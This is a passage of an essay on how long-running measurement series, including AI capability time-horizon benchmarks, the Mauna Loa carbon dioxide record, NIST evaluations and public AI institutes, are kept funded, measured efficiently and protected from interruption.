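Running each task fewer times usually loses less precision than using fewer tasks. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its time horizon. It always passed or always failed the rest, and repeating those adds almost no precision. If the model had even odds on every attempt at the mixed tasks, cutting the runs per task from six to three would halve the computing cost but increase the standard error of its success rate by only about 4%. Cutting to one run per task would increase the standard error by 18%, and halving the number of tasks while keeping six runs on each would increase it by 41%.

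By the same reasoning, timing one person on each of 90 tasks is better than timing three people on each of 30, as long as extra tasks are cheap to build, which very long tasks won't be. Also, if only one person attempts a task and fails, there is no measured time for it.

Cutting the longest tasks would hurt the measurements most. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about eight or 20. Eight and 20 hours are 1.3 doublings apart, or about five months of progress at the recent rate.

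Adaptive testing cuts the number of tasks more selectively. The keeper starts with tasks of middling difficulty and uses each result to choose the next task, as in many computerised school exams. A task provides the most information about a model's time horizon when the model has an even chance of completing it. Under METR's logistic curve, a task with a 90% chance of success provides 36% as much information as one with an even chance, and a task with a 99% chance provides 4%. A model with a 40-hour horizon has at least a 99% chance of completing nearly all tasks shorter than about 11 minutes.

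Skipping the 66 single-step tasks in METR's first suite would remove almost 400 runs from each measurement, more than a third of the total, but those runs are the cheapest. An adaptive test would spend most of its budget on the long tasks, because they are the informative ones, so it would reduce the number of runs far more than the cost. It would also make the 80% time horizon less certain, because it would provide less data on how success changes with task length. And it could miss a strong model's failures on easy tasks.

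Adaptive testing needs a good prior estimate of how hard each task is for AI, and the time a task takes humans predicts this better over some ranges than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with human time over most of the remaining range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours.

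Fithian's curves were also better than METR's standard method at predicting results left out of the fitting. This improvement is nearly free because it uses data METR has already paid for. Its main drawback is that the results are harder to explain. It also can't replace baselines on tasks beyond the current range, because there are no data there to show what shape the curve should take.

### Using AI to build tasks, and borrowing another series

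AI could in principle reduce the cost of building tasks. The evidence so far is discouraging for design, the hardest part, because METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Models may do better at narrower work, such as writing variations on a good task or looking for gaps in a scoring program. METR already uses them to find suspected cheating. If AI cut the time to build a task from 80 hours to 40, the keeper would save $180,000 on a set of 30, but the cost of timing people would stay the same.

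AI-written tasks also introduce a bias that adding more of them doesn't remove. A model may write problems that resemble its own training material, which would favour it and closely related models over those from other companies. The organisation maintaining the benchmark could check for this by comparing each model's results on AI-written and human-written tasks, but it would need enough human-written tasks to detect a difference.

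The cheapest substitute is to infer time horizons from another series. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Faisal reports a similar figure, a working week, from METR's new suite, though the two figures may not refer to the same models or success rate.

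Estimating the time horizon from a capability index costs almost nothing, but it assumes that the past relationship between the two still holds. Suppose that five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, and that the best models have gained 20 points since both were last measured. The horizon should then have grown 16-fold. If a doubling now takes six points, it has grown only about tenfold. The index alone isn't enough to determine which figure is right, so whoever maintains the estimates still has to pay for a direct measurement from time to time. Waiting makes that measurement more expensive, because it will require longer tasks.

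## Short research grants and the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record

Climate science provides a long, well-documented test of whether short grants can sustain a long series of measurements. In 1958 Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the observatory, and Keeling's son Ralph took over the record in 2005. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025), which Ralph co-wrote, gives his father's first reading as 313 parts per million and the level in May 2025 as 427.6. The graph of this rise is now one of the best-known in science, but the people who maintain the record have repeatedly had to find new money for it.

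*The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) describes a series of two- to three-year grants from the National Science Foundation as Charles David Keeling's most continuous source of support. He would have needed about 20 such grants in a row to cover the period from the start of the record in 1958 to his death in 2005. If each application had a 90% chance of success and a single refusal would have ended the record, it would have had only a 12% chance of lasting that long. For an even chance, each application would have needed a nearly 97% chance of success.

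If a second funder stepped in 90% of the time when the first refused, the chance of surviving all 20 rounds would rise from 12% to 82%. But if a general budget cut also stopped both funders in 5% of rounds, the chance would fall to 29%.

Keeling had at least ten funders between 1956 and 2005, according to a year-by-year chart that Sundquist and Keeling compiled from his letters, proposals and final reports. They included NASA, the Department of Energy, a United Nations programme and a research institute backed by electricity companies. Morgan and Keeling's updated version adds the oil company BP and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Some gaps in the chart reflect only the dates on proposals, so they don't prove that the money ran out. The chart also leaves out what government agencies spent directly on running the remote stations, so the grants never covered the full cost of the record.

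### A project with an end date

Keeling's first funding came mostly from the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month programme of worldwide research in 1957–58. Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, wanted surveys of carbon dioxide about once a decade, but Keeling wanted to measure it continuously with infrared analysers. Most of his seniors thought the analysers too expensive for the purpose, according to Spencer Weart's history *Money for Keeling* (American Institute of Physics, 2024). Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau found the money for the analysers.

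The analysers soon showed that carbon dioxide falls and rises each year as plants grow and decay, on top of a steady increase. Surveys once a decade would have missed the seasonal cycle. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* points out that with so few measurements, people could reasonably ask whether the later ones were consistent with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation.

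By November 1958 the money had nearly run out. Hans Suess, a colleague at Scripps, asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 intended for Suess's carbon-14 work, and turned to the Atomic Energy Commission to fund his own laboratory. They could do this because agencies in the 1950s let trusted scientists move money between projects. Weart writes that this personal style of funding had almost disappeared by the 1980s, when Keeling again needed help.

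### The cuts of 1963 and the gap in 1964

In 1963 Congress cut the federal budget, and the Weather Bureau had to stop funding research that wasn't directly related to forecasting. Staff at Mauna Loa heard that the observatory would probably close. The carbon dioxide programme needed roughly $100,000 a year, and Keeling and his allies persuaded the NSF to provide enough to continue it. In his memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998), Keeling concluded that environmental time series had "no particular priority in the funding world", even if their main value lay in continuity (quoted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close*).

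The measurements stopped for a period in 1964. The Scripps page mentions this shutdown, but begins by saying that the measurements continued "without interruption". Sundquist and Keeling describe a brief interruption that year, after budget cuts and staff reductions at both Scripps and Mauna Loa. The American Institute of Physics adds that the analyser broke down in the spring despite the staff's long hours, and that the gap is visible in the graph. The cuts and the breakdown probably both caused the gap, since a smaller staff would have more trouble keeping a delicate instrument running. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for funding for a full-time technician.

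The gap did little damage to the long trend. Keeling kept his methods and his reference gases (tanks of gas with a known amount of carbon dioxide, used to check the analysers), so he could still compare new readings with old ones. Closing the programme would have done much more damage. Scandinavian scientists had also been measuring carbon dioxide, but their readings varied widely as winds crossed farms and forests. Keeling thought many years might have passed before anyone else produced data as good as his.

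Funds for the continuous analyser in Antarctica ran out, and Keeling had to rely on flasks of air collected there and sent back to Scripps.

### Why agencies called the work routine

Keeling's position remained insecure even after official recognition. In 1965 a presidential advisory panel that included him recommended that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" keep measuring carbon dioxide for at least several decades. Within weeks, Lester Machta, a Weather Bureau manager, invited a Swedish expert to help start a larger monitoring programme. His letter cited the recommendation but left out the collaborators. The following March, Machta told Keeling he hoped government scientists could relieve him of the need to study long-term changes, so that he could use his creativity on other questions.

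In an earlier letter about who should supply reference gases, Machta had asked what would happen if Keeling lost interest or became unable to continue. His worry was reasonable, because a programme that depends on one person is fragile however good that person is. But Sundquist and Keeling point out that neither of the agencies Machta had in mind had yet shown it could do the work independently.

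NSF officials objected for a different reason: they wanted new findings. The American Institute of Physics, drawing partly on Keeling's memoir, reports that they told him they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. In the 1970s an official asked him to separate the basic research in his programme from the routine part so that another agency could pay for the routine part. He did not reply. At one point a programme manager required him to make two discoveries a year. Morgan and Keeling say the manager worked at the NSF, while Sundquist and Keeling link the requirement to Department of Energy funding, and both cite the memoir.

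These officials had a case, since an agency that promises to fund every useful series forever will eventually have little left for new research. But they were wrong to think the measurements had become routine. In the early 1970s Keeling's group compared several kinds of analyser and got different results, because Keeling had mixed the reference gases with nitrogen, whereas real air also contains oxygen. The group had to raise the whole record by 2.5 to 4 parts per million, which is about one and a half to two and a third years of growth at the average rate since 1958 of about 1.7 parts per million a year. If someone else had taken over the record then with a different kind of analyser, and nobody had compared it with the old one, the switch could have looked like a sudden change in atmospheric carbon dioxide.

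Short grants had one clear benefit, because each successful application showed that other scientists still considered the work sound. But according to the Scripps page, good reviews were easier to get than steady money. The bigger danger than bad reviews was that agencies would change their priorities between grants, so a longer grant would have protected Keeling more than an easier competition would have.

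### NOAA's second record

NOAA took over running the Mauna Loa Observatory in 1973 and built its own carbon dioxide programme, which eventually became much larger than Keeling's. By 2025 NOAA was measuring at more than 50 stations worldwide, compared with about a dozen for Scripps.

A second record helps each group find mistakes it might not have noticed alone, because if two groups measure the same air with separate methods and disagree, at least one of them has a problem. A second record also protects against one group losing its funding or key staff. In 1995, NOAA took over from Scripps the preparation of reference gases for other laboratories, so the rest of the field no longer depended on Keeling's group for them. Keeling thought Mauna Loa was important enough for two sets of measurements, because NOAA's programme might have problems in the future.

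The second record also made Keeling's easier to cut. When two groups report the same carbon dioxide level, a budget official can reasonably ask why the government should pay for both. This looks more wasteful the better the records agree, even though that agreement is the reason to trust them. In the early 1980s the NSF, NOAA and the Department of Energy worked together to move all carbon dioxide measurements under NOAA's control. According to the Scripps page, this was the most serious threat Keeling's programme faced, and better coordination between agencies doesn't necessarily help a university series.

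At the start of 1981 Keeling seemed to have run out of sponsors. The director of Scripps appealed to Edward Frieman, a senior official at the Department of Energy, who agreed to help. The new Reagan administration then planned to end the department's funding for carbon dioxide monitoring. Al Gore, then a congressman, held a hearing in March at which well-known scientists testified, and the press coverage embarrassed the administration into keeping the programme. In 1982 the electricity industry's research institute provided an unexpected grant, but the Department of Energy remained the main source of money for the day-to-day work.

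The NOAA and Scripps records are only partly independent. NOAA gives Scripps an annual grant, collects samples for it, and maintains the buildings at remote sites. Having two sets of instruments can protect against an error in one of them, but closing the building that houses both could interrupt both records. Two AI capability series that relied on the same donor would have a similar weakness.

### The shortfall of 2013 and 2014

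By 2013 the record was famous and again short of money. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, reprinted from Nature, reports that Ralph Keeling received about $700,000 a year from the NSF and the Department of Energy until the NSF stopped paying in 2010. He cut staff and kept the carbon dioxide programme going on about $350,000. Funding was also running out for his record of atmospheric oxygen, which helps scientists work out how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants absorb. Chemistry World reported that he was about $400,000 short for 2014. He told the magazine that each agency could easily decide that another should pay for the record.

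NOAA was the obvious agency to help, but its monitoring division had lost 12% of its budget since 2011. The division's director, Jim Butler, said NOAA couldn't simply absorb the Scripps carbon dioxide stations, because the two networks were valuable for being independent of each other. He was more willing to take on the oxygen measurements, which NOAA did not already make.

Commercial demand didn't fill the gap either. Earth Networks, a monitoring company that supplied Keeling with a sensor for Mauna Loa, announced plans in 2011 for 100 greenhouse-gas stations. Two years later it had 25 and, according to its president, no significant customers. Keeling also thought a private donor would want to see stable government support first, and he didn't have it.

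In July 2013 he appealed to the public for donations. Nature later reported that the appeal raised about $20,000, or 5% of the following year's shortfall. The American Institute of Physics says the appeal paid salaries until the publicity brought in more money, but $20,000 would have covered less than three weeks of even the reduced budget. The same passage also places the crisis under President George W. Bush, who had left office in 2009. The publicity may still have been worth more than the donations. In September 2014 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy announced a grant of $500,000 over five years. At $100,000 a year, the grant covered a quarter of the 2014 shortfall, so it helped but did not replace government funding.

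### The proposal to close the observatory

The threat in 2025 was different because it reached several funders at once. SpaceDaily carried a report that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had recommended cancelling the lease on the NOAA office in Hilo, which maintains the measurements on Mauna Loa. The Trump administration then proposed a 2026 budget that would close the observatory and three other American greenhouse-gas sites, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump's Budget Would End 7 Decades of Mauna Loa Greenhouse Gas Measurements*. In The Economist's *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications* (2025), Ralph Keeling said the budget would also eliminate NOAA's research office and make major cuts to climate research at NASA, the Department of Energy and the NSF.

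These agencies included the ones that had rescued the record before. Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that the NSF had been a safety net in 1963 but was now facing cuts too. Having ten past funders offers limited protection if most of them get their money from the same Congress.

By August 2025 Congress had left NOAA's budget largely intact while it reviewed the proposal. But Congress sets agency budgets a year at a time, so even a favourable vote would not protect the observatory for long. Revkin's *A Vital Challenge* described cuts to federal science as still under way in May 2026. Lavelle's *Global Scientists Anticipate Less Reliance on the US in Future Carbon Monitoring* reports that researchers abroad now expect the United States to play a smaller role.

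Keeling responded by starting the Keeling Curve Foundation, which promotes support for long environmental records in general. It will need to persuade people who already agree that the data matter. Revkin quotes William Happer, a physicist who thinks more carbon dioxide is good for the planet but wants the government to keep measuring it. Happer says members of Congress ask scientists who run long records, "Aren't you finished yet?"

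### Why the record survived

Commitment, the most obvious explanation for the Mauna Loa record's survival, wasn't enough by itself. Keeling spent nearly 50 years defending the measurements, and his son has spent another 20. But the elder Keeling also wanted continuous measurements in Antarctica, and he lost the analyser there. The Antarctic work was expensive, and flasks were a cheaper substitute.

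The programme was cheap enough to rescue. In 1958, $10,000 was enough to keep it running, and in 1981 a single official could find the money. Its annual cost also changed little after inflation. American consumer prices rose about sevenfold between 1963 and 2010, so the $100,000 a year that Keeling needed in 1963 was worth about as much as the $700,000 that his son received before the NSF stopped paying. By 2013 the programme covered 13 sites.

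Having several funders helped Keeling because they rarely all refused at the same time. It also gave him some independence, since he could look elsewhere when an agency wanted to take over his work. However, he had to spend a great deal of time on proposals and negotiations. Scripps supplemented his grants with salaries and facilities, partly using money from the state of California.

The Mauna Loa record's fame drew attention to the crises of 1981 and 2013 but prevented neither. Morgan and Keeling argue that the record's global importance can even make funding harder to get, because many environmental programmes cover a particular region or discipline and the people running them don't feel responsible for the planet as a whole.

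All these explanations suffer from a selection effect. People study the Mauna Loa record because it survived, while a series that stopped after eight years usually leaves no famous graph or memoir. Suppose that 100 similar series had begun in 1958, that 90 of them had determined leaders, and that 12 survived purely by luck. About 11 of the survivors would have had determined leaders, and a historian who looked only at those 12 might conclude that determination had saved them. To check this, the historian would need to know how many of the 88 failures had equally determined leaders.

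The value of a long series is hard to estimate from those that survived, because nobody knows what the abandoned ones would have found. Sundquist and Keeling point to a successful one, Britain's ozone measurements in Antarctica, which began during the International Geophysical Year, as the Mauna Loa record did, and led to the discovery of the ozone hole nearly 30 years later. The Mauna Loa story also comes largely from the Keelings, and the officials who wanted to consolidate the measurements might tell it differently.

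An AI capability series has one advantage over Keeling's record, which has a gap in spring 1964 that nobody can go back and fill. If the keeper of an AI series runs out of money for six months, it can later test the models it missed, provided that the companies still offer them.

Keeling could ask for roughly the same amount each time, after inflation, but a group that measures AI capabilities may need much more money at each renewal to build and time longer tasks. Short grants at least let the group revise its budget often. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 512-fold during a three-year grant, and the group could hardly know at the start which tasks it would need at the end.

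A nonprofit that keeps a record of AI capabilities is also more exposed to funding gaps than Keeling was, because it has no university to pay its researchers between grants. If it lets them go, AI companies will readily hire them.

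## Standing public programmes

Each agency that paid for Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements could decide every few years that the work was another agency's responsibility. Governments avoid this problem with unemployment and inflation figures by making one office responsible for them. A law sets out what the office must produce, and the legislature funds it every year. Permanent staff maintain the methods when individuals leave. The office announces its release dates months ahead, and rules limit what ministers can see or do before publication.

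### Where the protections fail

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the monthly unemployment rate, has all of these protections, and in 2025 two of them failed. On 1 August President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner hours after it reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for earlier months. He claimed, without evidence, that she had manipulated the figures. Career staff kept producing them, but her successors know they may be dismissed for reporting unwelcome figures. Much of the government then shut down from 1 October to 12 November because Congress had failed to agree on a budget. Although its legal mandate, staff and release calendar were still in place, the bureau could not carry out its October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

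For AI, it would be safer for the law to require regular, comparable measurements and leave the choice of tasks to the office's staff. If the law named a particular test, the office would have to keep running it long after it was saturated. A requirement only to report on AI progress would let a future director drop the measurements and summarise other people's.

A separate budget line stops a director from spending the money on something else, but it also gives legislators an easy item to cut. American agencies also start preparing their budget requests about 18 months before the financial year begins, so an AI office would have to guess which tasks it would need, as a group applying for a three-year grant does.

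Fixed release dates make delays easy to notice. But AI companies launch models whenever they like, so if the office published every six months, a company could launch just after the cut-off and go half a year without an official result. The office could add results between the main releases, as METR does, but then officials would have some choice about when bad news comes out.

### Speech recognition

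NIST's tests of speech recognition, text search and face recognition are the closest precedents for a public AI series. Other agencies paid for much of this work, and how long each series lasted seems to have depended more on their needs than on NIST's permanence.

American funders had lost faith in speech recognition by the 1970s. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, describe two harsh assessments of language technology in the 1960s and a later ten-year break in funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Funding resumed in the mid-1980s, with a requirement that systems be tested. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the programme manager Charles Wayne with this approach, and think that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Several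 teams worked on the same problem with the same data, and NIST scored their systems under rules known in advance. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) presents this neutral scoring as a protection against "glamour and deceit".

DARPA therefore funded measurement to control its research spending, and had no particular reason to maintain a trend line. Cieri and colleagues explain that such programmes run until they reach their goals or spend their money.

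NIST's main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. On broadcast news, the lowest rate fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998. Programme managers generally responded to such progress by choosing harder material. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007) lists the broadcast news tests as running only from 1996 to 1999, and the telephone conversation tests only from 1997 to 2001.

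A new series, Rich Transcription, began in 2002 and covered news, telephone calls and meetings. It served a DARPA programme with ambitious targets. Woodland (2004), in *STT Overview*, lists a fivefold cut in telephone errors over five years, which works out at 27% a year, and says that continuation would depend on meeting the targets. By 2004 one team had reduced the best error rate on the previous year's telephone test from 20.4% to 16.1%, a cut of 21%. The programme ran only from 2002 to 2004. The shortfall may have contributed to its end, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

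NIST's tests shrank at about the same time. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the autumn 2004 round was the last to include news or telephone speech. From 2005 the tests covered only meetings in English, and the last round listed was in 2009. Transcribing meetings was still hard. Fiscus, Radde and Garofolo reported a lowest word error rate of 30.0% in 2005, a third lower than the year before. Two years later, Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo reported lowest rates between 40.6% and 49.8% in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*. The 2007 figures included stretches in which up to four people spoke at once, so they don't necessarily mean that the systems had got worse, but they do rule out saturation as the reason for stopping the tests.

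NIST doesn't seem to have announced an end to the series. Its page still described the series in the present tense in August 2022, 13 years after the last round. By July 2026 the page had moved to NIST's *Past Projects*, alongside many evaluations whose dates match those of a DARPA or intelligence research programme (2006 to 2011, 2011 to 2015, 2018 to 2021, 2022 to 2025). At least five of the nine speech and language evaluations that NIST listed in 2008 as running "to present" are now there too. NIST has kept its expertise in testing for decades, but its evaluations don't provide one unbroken trend in most of these subjects.

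The recordings have outlasted the tests. DARPA started the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 to store and share language data, and required it to become self-supporting through fees. The consortium still distributes data from Rich Transcription, so a researcher could in principle run today's systems on the old tests and fill in part of the missing trend. However, those systems may have trained on the recordings.

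### Text retrieval and what it was worth

NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) tests how well software finds documents that answer a query. It grew out of work for DARPA, which paid Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a large set of documents for its own programme. She persuaded the agency to share the set and let outside researchers compete. The first conference, in 1992, used about 750,000 documents, while the largest set in common use before then had held about 12,000.

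*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) totals what each party paid. The amounts below are in millions of 2009 dollars.

| Years | NIST | DARPA | Other government agencies | Non-government | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991–1993 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1994–1997 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1998–2002 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
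| 2003–2008 | 3.9 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 11.1 |
| 2009 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| All years | 11.2 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 1.9 | 29.0 |

(One sentence in the study gives a total of $41.7m, but its tables add up to $29.0m, and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), in *Information about Information*, also put public support at about $29m.)

The other agencies included the National Security Agency and the CIA, which have a lot of documents to search. In 2003 DARPA stopped contributing, after providing nearly a quarter of the previous year's budget. The other agencies paid more, and the total fell by 13%. In 2009 the other agencies cut their share from $850,000 to $75,000, but NIST added $360,000 and DARPA resumed funding with $292,000, so the total fell by only 16%. Ralph Keeling lost half his funding when one agency withdrew in 2010. TREC's host could make up part of a loss from its own budget, which is probably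 the most useful thing a standing institution offers a measurement series. The accounts show almost no spending in 1997, but researchers paid to attend that year's conference, so this looks like a bookkeeping quirk.

NIST hired Rowe and colleagues to find out whether the money was well spent. They asked American researchers how much TREC had been worth to their organisations, through a series of bids that went up or down with each answer. They then divided the benefits by the costs, discounting both to 1991 values:

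ratio = Σ Bₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ Σ Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

Here *Bₜ* and *Cₜ* are the benefits and costs *t* years after 1991, and *r* is 7%, the rate that the US government prescribes for such studies. Respondents reported benefits of $53.3m, and the costs, including travel to the conference, were $15.9m, so the benefit-cost ratio was 3.35. Scaling up the benefits to include organisations that hadn't answered, in proportion to their research budgets, raised the ratio to 5.07.

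Both figures depend on a small group of people who liked TREC. Of the 93 American respondents, at least 89 had used its test data. Companies accounted for 86% of the reported benefits, but only 28 respondents worked for one. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the opening bid can influence the final answer, and that some people may have been unable to judge what they would have paid. On the other hand, they left out the benefits to foreign users and to people who only search the web. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of a decade's improvement in web search, which would be worth billions of hours, but Rowe and colleagues sensibly excluded this estimate as too subjective. TREC would have lost money only if respondents had overstated its value more than threefold, so it probably paid for itself.

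The result is only partly relevant to AI capability trends. TREC's users valued the test collections most. Of those who used them, 85% called them very important to their research, compared with 55% for the workshops. Anyone could reuse a collection to develop a better search engine. Many of the tasks in a capability series have to stay private, because a model trained on them would get a misleading score, so the series can't offer companies and universities the same benefit. It would have to justify its cost mainly by improving the decisions of people who read the trend, and that benefit is harder to value in money.

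Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told the researchers that TREC had revitalised work on information retrieval but had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its document sets hadn't kept up with those of the search companies. TREC's budget hardly grew from 1998 to 2009, averaging about $1.8m a year and never exceeding $2.2m. An AI series with a similarly flat budget would fall behind much faster, since the tasks it needs get more expensive as AI improves.

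### Face recognition

NIST has done better at tracking progress over time in face recognition. It counts three early evaluations in 1994, 1995 and 1996, followed by tests of commercial systems in 2000 and 2002. More followed in 2006, 2010, 2014 and 2018.

According to Cover Pages, the 2002 test had six sponsors, which were NIST, DARPA, the National Institute of Justice, the State Department, the Transportation Security Administration and the FBI. Several of them were deciding whether to use the technology. Congress had also required a report on biometric systems for the borders after the attacks of September 2001, and NIST used the test results to recommend combining fingerprints and faces. The test therefore had a legal purpose and paying customers inside the government, while speech recognition depended more on an agency that wanted to finish a research project and move on to other work.

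NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* states that the main goal of the next round was to measure progress. The best systems wrongly rejected 20% of matching faces in 2002 and 1% in 2006, according to Live Science's *Feds*, although some of the 13 entrants did no better than the 2002 results. NIST then reported another 20-fold improvement between 2014 and 2018, this time in searching a database for a matching photograph. It tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers, which it described as the bulk of the industry. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks* puts the lowest error rate at 0.2% in 2018, down from 4% about five years earlier.

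Multiplying the two improvements to get a 400-fold gain would be wrong, because checking whether two photographs show the same person is a different task from finding one person in a large database. The later comparison also covers only good-quality photographs. A series run by one body under one name can still contain several trends that users have to keep separate.

NIST now runs the tests continuously, so it can produce new results without waiting for a sponsor to pay for another round. On the main tracks, a developer may submit new software once every four months, which limits the workload and gives the developer fewer chances to adjust its software to the test.

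This works partly because NIST knows who is in each photograph, so the correct answers are cheap and stay cheap as the software improves. The same is true of meeting transcripts, though, and the speech series still ended. Three cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that an AI series would be more likely to last with a sponsor that regularly needs the results for its own work, such as an agency that buys AI systems or has to defend against them.

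### When the only large payer leaves

The US Agency for International Development started the Demographic and Health Surveys in 1984 and was their dominant sponsor. The programme supported more than 400 household surveys in over 90 countries, on subjects such as births, child deaths, nutrition and vaccination. Many of these countries have incomplete official records of births and deaths, so the surveys are a main source of national health figures.

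In February 2025 the Trump administration ended the programme along with most American foreign aid. Surveys in progress stopped. For a time, staff couldn't process requests for data from earlier surveys, because the archive depended on the same contract. The Gates Foundation later provided interim funding so that some of the unfinished surveys could go ahead.

The foundation's grant kept fieldwork from going to waste, but it did not replace a permanent sponsor. UNICEF runs similar household surveys with its own questions and timetable, so a country that switches programmes may not be able to tell whether a change in its child vaccination rate is real. The agency had kept the surveys going for four decades, longer than any of NIST's face or speech series has lasted, and that lasting support made it easy for other funders to keep their contributions small.

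### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments treat AI measurement as a continuing function. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes over time. They wanted governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and research progress, including benchmark results, computing costs and the number of papers in each field.

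Governments would choose the objectives and keep the core data and tools. Universities and companies could do some of the specialised work. Whittlestone and Clark argued that this would develop skilled public staff and make the government less dependent on outsiders. They also thought that projects at think tanks and companies might not last as long as mandated government functions. One of their examples is Amazon's annual warehouse robot contest, which ran from 2015 to 2017. They understood that Amazon ended it because progress had been slower than it hoped. Slow progress is a poor reason to end a series of measurements, because a long record should show changes in pace.

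They worried most that a government might create a measurement office and then ignore it, so they wanted the first pilots to meet a clear demand from policymakers. The face recognition tests support that advice. But policymakers' demands change with governments, and an office that measures only what current ministers want will end up with several short data series. The office could reserve part of its budget for a few measurements that stay the same whoever is in power, and use the rest for requests.

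### The public AI institutes

Since 2023 governments have built much of the capacity that Whittlestone and Clark called for. The British government funded a taskforce with £100m in 2023 and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament requires it to exist. It tests leading models before and after release. In December 2025 it published a report on trends in its results since 2023, which is closer to a public capability series than anything the American or European bodies had produced by then.

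The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Congress allowed up to $10m for the institute in the 2024 financial year. AI companies give the center access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Its public reports in 2025 dealt with particular models, such as a September comparison of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Such reports would form a series only if the center kept its tests comparable from one report to the next.

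The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. The EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and the Commission can fine companies that refuse. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the office is a regulator, and the act doesn't require it to publish a capability trend. It could test one model that raised concerns thoroughly and never repeat the tests.

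The sums involved are large enough to fund a series of measurements. At the $8m a year in the earlier example, £100m would pay for well over a decade, if costs didn't rise. But none of the three bodies started with a legal duty to publish comparable results every year, and without one a director can always move staff to work that seems more urgent.

### Political control, secrecy and hiring

A government can easily redirect an institute of this kind, as Britain and the United States both did when they renamed theirs in 2025. Britain sharpened its institute's focus on crime and national security, and said the institute would no longer concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. The United States put more emphasis on helping industry. Neither change required new legislation. Both institutes continued testing, so this was much less serious than what happened to the health surveys. But an institute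 could stop measuring general capability trends in the same way if a minister decided that only cyberattacks or biological weapons mattered.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem because it is often justified. An institute shouldn't publish tasks that would help someone build a weapon, and companies have good reasons to protect details of unreleased models. Whittlestone and Clark accepted that some security monitoring would rely on classified data. For most other purposes, they proposed that governments test systems anyone can buy, with no more access than an ordinary customer. Governments would then not need companies' permission to publish the results. A government could run both public and secret tests, as long as the public series didn't depend on the secret one.

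Hiring is slow, and pay is low by industry standards. The top salary on the main American civil service pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, about two-thirds of the lowest salary in Mechanize's advertisement for engineers. Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, nearly as long as the time horizon's recent doubling time. Contractors can help, since the government can set the rules and pay someone else to build tasks and time people on them. But a contract that has to be renewed every year or two would bring back many of Keeling's difficulties.

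Governments also want their own AI industries to succeed. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal includes measuring national competitiveness and stimulating commercial activity, as well as looking for harm. An office with both jobs could please its minister without falsifying anything, by choosing tests on which domestic companies do well or by examining foreign models more closely than local ones. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, so its center is open to this suspicion.

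NIST's record on face recognition is the best evidence that a government body can publish unfavourable findings about an industry its own department promotes. Its 2019 tests, a year after the Gender Shades audit, found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and it published about 1,200 pages of additional analysis identifying problems in specific systems. The department was responsible for promoting the industry then, as it is now. NIST tested many companies' systems by a common method, which probably helped because it left officials little room to favour one company. An AI institute that picks one or two models for each report has much more discretion.

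## Costs shared among the users

If one government is the only funder of a series of AI capability measurements, it can end the series by withdrawing its money. Sharing the cost among users makes the series less dependent on any one funder, and no user has to pay a large share. But each user is still better off if the others pay, so a shared scheme works best when those who pay get something that non-payers can't.

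### Country shares

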